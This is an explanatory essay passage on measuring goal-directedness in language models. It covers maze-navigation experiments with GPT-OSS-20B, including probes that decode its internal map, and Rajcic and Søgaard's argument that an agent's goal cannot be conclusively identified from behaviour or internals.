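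Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, 300 mazes drawn in text, and the model attempted each one ten times. It could see the whole maze and had to reach a goal square by moving one square at a time. The mazes measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from completely open to dense with walls. The researchers stopped each attempt once it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest route, to exclude cases in which the model was stuck walking back and forth.

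The proportion of moves on a shortest route fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest mazes to 78.7 per cent in the largest, and from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

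Arghal and colleagues also added keys to some mazes. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

In another test, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. With the key there, slightly more of its moves were optimal (76.0 per cent, against 74.3 per cent without it), but it reached the goal less often (71.4 per cent of the time, against 75.5 per cent). The differences are small, but they illustrate how an agent can do better at single steps and worse at the whole task. The useless key resembles the drawings that distract the boat builder.

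To find out how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. The network classified each square as a wall, the goal, the model's own position or empty, and was correct about 70 per cent of the time. The resulting map was blurred, but on average it placed the goal and the model less than two squares from their true positions.

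They then judged the model's moves against this decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is an attractive way to separate error from aimlessness, but it calls for caution. An agent has only four moves, and often two of them are equally good, so even a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would make a fair number of its mistakes look optimal. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than they fitted the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest this happened because they had reduced a blurred map to one position for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed several candidate positions,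 the moves fitted the map better than the real maze, but allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

It is also unclear whether the decoded map guides the model. If it does, changing the internal activity that encodes the map should change what the model does. In preliminary experiments, this worked only when Arghal and colleagues changed the activity in every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. They may therefore have found information that the model contains but does not act on.

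They also tried to read the model's plans from its activity. They predicted its next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time from its activity after it had reasoned about what to do, compared with 41.5 per cent from its activity before. They could predict its next five moves better from its activity before it reasoned, but even then they got all five right only 7.3 per cent of the time, against about 0.1 per cent by guessing. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model's attention from the whole route to the next step.

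### Which goal it is

Every measure that starts from a particular goal assumes that we can say what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither an agent's behaviour nor its internal workings can show conclusively what its goal is.

A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all these goals produce the same run. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Every route then leads to the same place, so wandering at random is as good as any other policy. Goals are even harder to infer when there are other agents. If one mouse sees another turn away from the cheese, it can't tell whether the other is bluffing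 or has a poor sense of smell.

Looking inside the agent may not help identify its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese itself. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then tried to tell from each network's internal settings which task it had learned, but did no better than chance.

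Some researchers conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a researcher's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They would rather observe how an agent behaves in realistic simulations, for instance whether it persists, without first deciding what its goals are.

One reply is that we can vary the circumstances. If we offer the mouse a choice between cheese and yellow wax, or between cheese and bread, we can rule out some possible goals. Arghal and colleagues note that an experimenter who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions that language models are unlikely to satisfy. There will always be finer distinctions left to test, though many won't matter. If the builder has no boat, we can tell that she hasn't reached her goal without knowing whether she wants a wooden boat or just any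 boat.

The verdict on her depends on whether she wants a boat or the perfect design. We could test this by offering her a finished boat of a slightly inferior design. If she sails away in it, she probably wanted a boat. We could also ask her, though an honest answer may not match what she does.

The experiment with small networks is weaker evidence than the philosophical argument. Sorting data into two groups isn't much like pursuing a goal over time, and one method's failure to find something in a network doesn't show that nothing was there. Arghal and colleagues did recover a rough location for the goal square from their model's activity while it was working. But a system might represent a place without trying to reach it, so this doesn't show that reaching the square was the model's goal.

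Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing measures may be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. The boat builder's case gives their view some support, since she scores almost perfectly if we count the choices that fit her goal and very badly if we compare her results with her skills. But two measures can give different results and both be factual. The first is the proportion of her days that she spends as a successful builder would, and the second is the proportion of her skill that ends up in a boat. The second is closer to what we want to know when we ask whether she is well directed.
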